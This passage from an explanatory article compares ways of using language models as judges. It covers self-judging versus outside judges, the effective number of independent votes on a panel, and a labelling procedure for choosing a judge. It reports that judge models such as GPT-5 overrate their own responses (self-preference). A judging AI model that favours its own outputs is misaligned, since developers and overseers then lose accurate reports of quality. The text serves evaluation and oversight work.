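An outside judge may also be less accurate than the model it replaces. In the experiment by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 reached the correct verdict on code 97% of the time, compared with 77% for Gemma 3 27B and 46% for Gemma 3 4B.

The HealthBench results show that replacing self-judging with a weak outside judge can replace overrating with underrating. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points, but Gemma 3 12B underrated it by 8.1 and Gemma 3 4B by 12.5. Two stronger outside judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overrated GPT-5 by only 1.0 and 1.9 points. These errors are again measured against a vote among models, not human judgement, but they suggest that an outside judge reduces bias only if it can recognise good work. Weak judges can also be too lenient, as in Tanveer's comparison, where the weakest reviewer accepted nearly every wrong answer.

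### How many independent votes a panel holds

A panel of judges seems to avoid the choice altogether. Verga and colleagues proposed one in 2024, made up of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, it did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Laddha and colleagues' formula for a panel's variance also gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, k judges are worth about

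effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. On the main dataset, the correlation between judges (r) was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

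On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A panel can still be useful to a developer who has no labels and so cannot know which judge is best, since the nine judges averaged only 67.5% on the main dataset. Kohli's dataset also included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

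Newer models from different companies seem no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the correlation between the judges' errors, as with the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise made independent errors on 6% of the pairs, the label mistakes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.21. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise, but on a panel of weaker open models, where it matters less.

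They also tried combining strong and weak judges, which adds independent votes but helps only if those votes are good enough. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone were right 93.3% of the time. On a second set of questions about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

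Counting every vote as separate evidence can also make a difference due to chance look real. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. In up to 28% of the samples, a test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference between two sets of responses, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

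### Choosing a judge for one application

A developer can settle the question for a particular application by labelling some responses and testing the candidates on them:

1. Collect responses that the generator has actually produced, and have people who know the subject label each one as acceptable or not, without seeing any judge's verdict.
2. Use some of them to improve the judging prompt, and set the rest aside for the final test.
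3. Give the same-model judge and the outside judge the same instructions, each in a new session and without the author's name. Anthropic also suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown".
4. Measure each judge's recall and false-rejection rate on the responses set aside.
5. List which of the generator's own errors each judge caught, and which only one of them caught.

The number of wrong responses limits how precisely the test can measure a judge's recall. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks for a first evaluation, but that is too few to compare judges. A judge that catches 15 of 20 errors has a recall of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 89%. If it catches 75 of 100, the interval narrows to about 66% to 82%. A generator that is wrong a fifth of the time would need to produce about 500 responses to yield 100 errors.

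Adding user-reported failures saves some labelling, but adding responses that one of the candidate judges has rejected would inflate that judge's recall. Even a good judge does not remove the need for human labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction for bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

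Here is an invented result for 100 wrong and 400 correct responses:

| Judge | Wrong responses caught | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 60 | 20 |
| Strong outside model | 70 | 40 |
| Weak outside model | 55 | 80 |

The weak outside model catches fewer errors than the model judging its own responses and rejects more good responses, even though it is independent. The strong outside model catches 10 more errors than self-judging does but also rejects 20 more good responses. It is the better choice if missing an error is more than twice as bad as rejecting a good response.

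The totals also don't show which errors each judge caught. If both judges caught 50 of the same errors, the outside model caught 20 that the same model missed, and the same model caught 10 that the outside model missed. Rejecting a response when either judge objects would then catch 80 errors, but it would also produce 40 to 60 false rejections, depending on how many the two judges have in common.

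To compare several generators, the developer needs labels for each of them, because a judge may be more lenient with some than with others. The labels make it possible to correct the pass rates:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − share of wrong responses accepted) / (share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted)

In the earlier example of two equally good generators, this gives (0.88 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.80 for the judge's own responses and (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80 for its rival's. The correction becomes unreliable when a judge accepts wrong responses almost as often as correct ones, because the divisor is then close to zero. It also holds only for the models and prompt that the developer tested, so the developer needs a new sample for a new version of either model.
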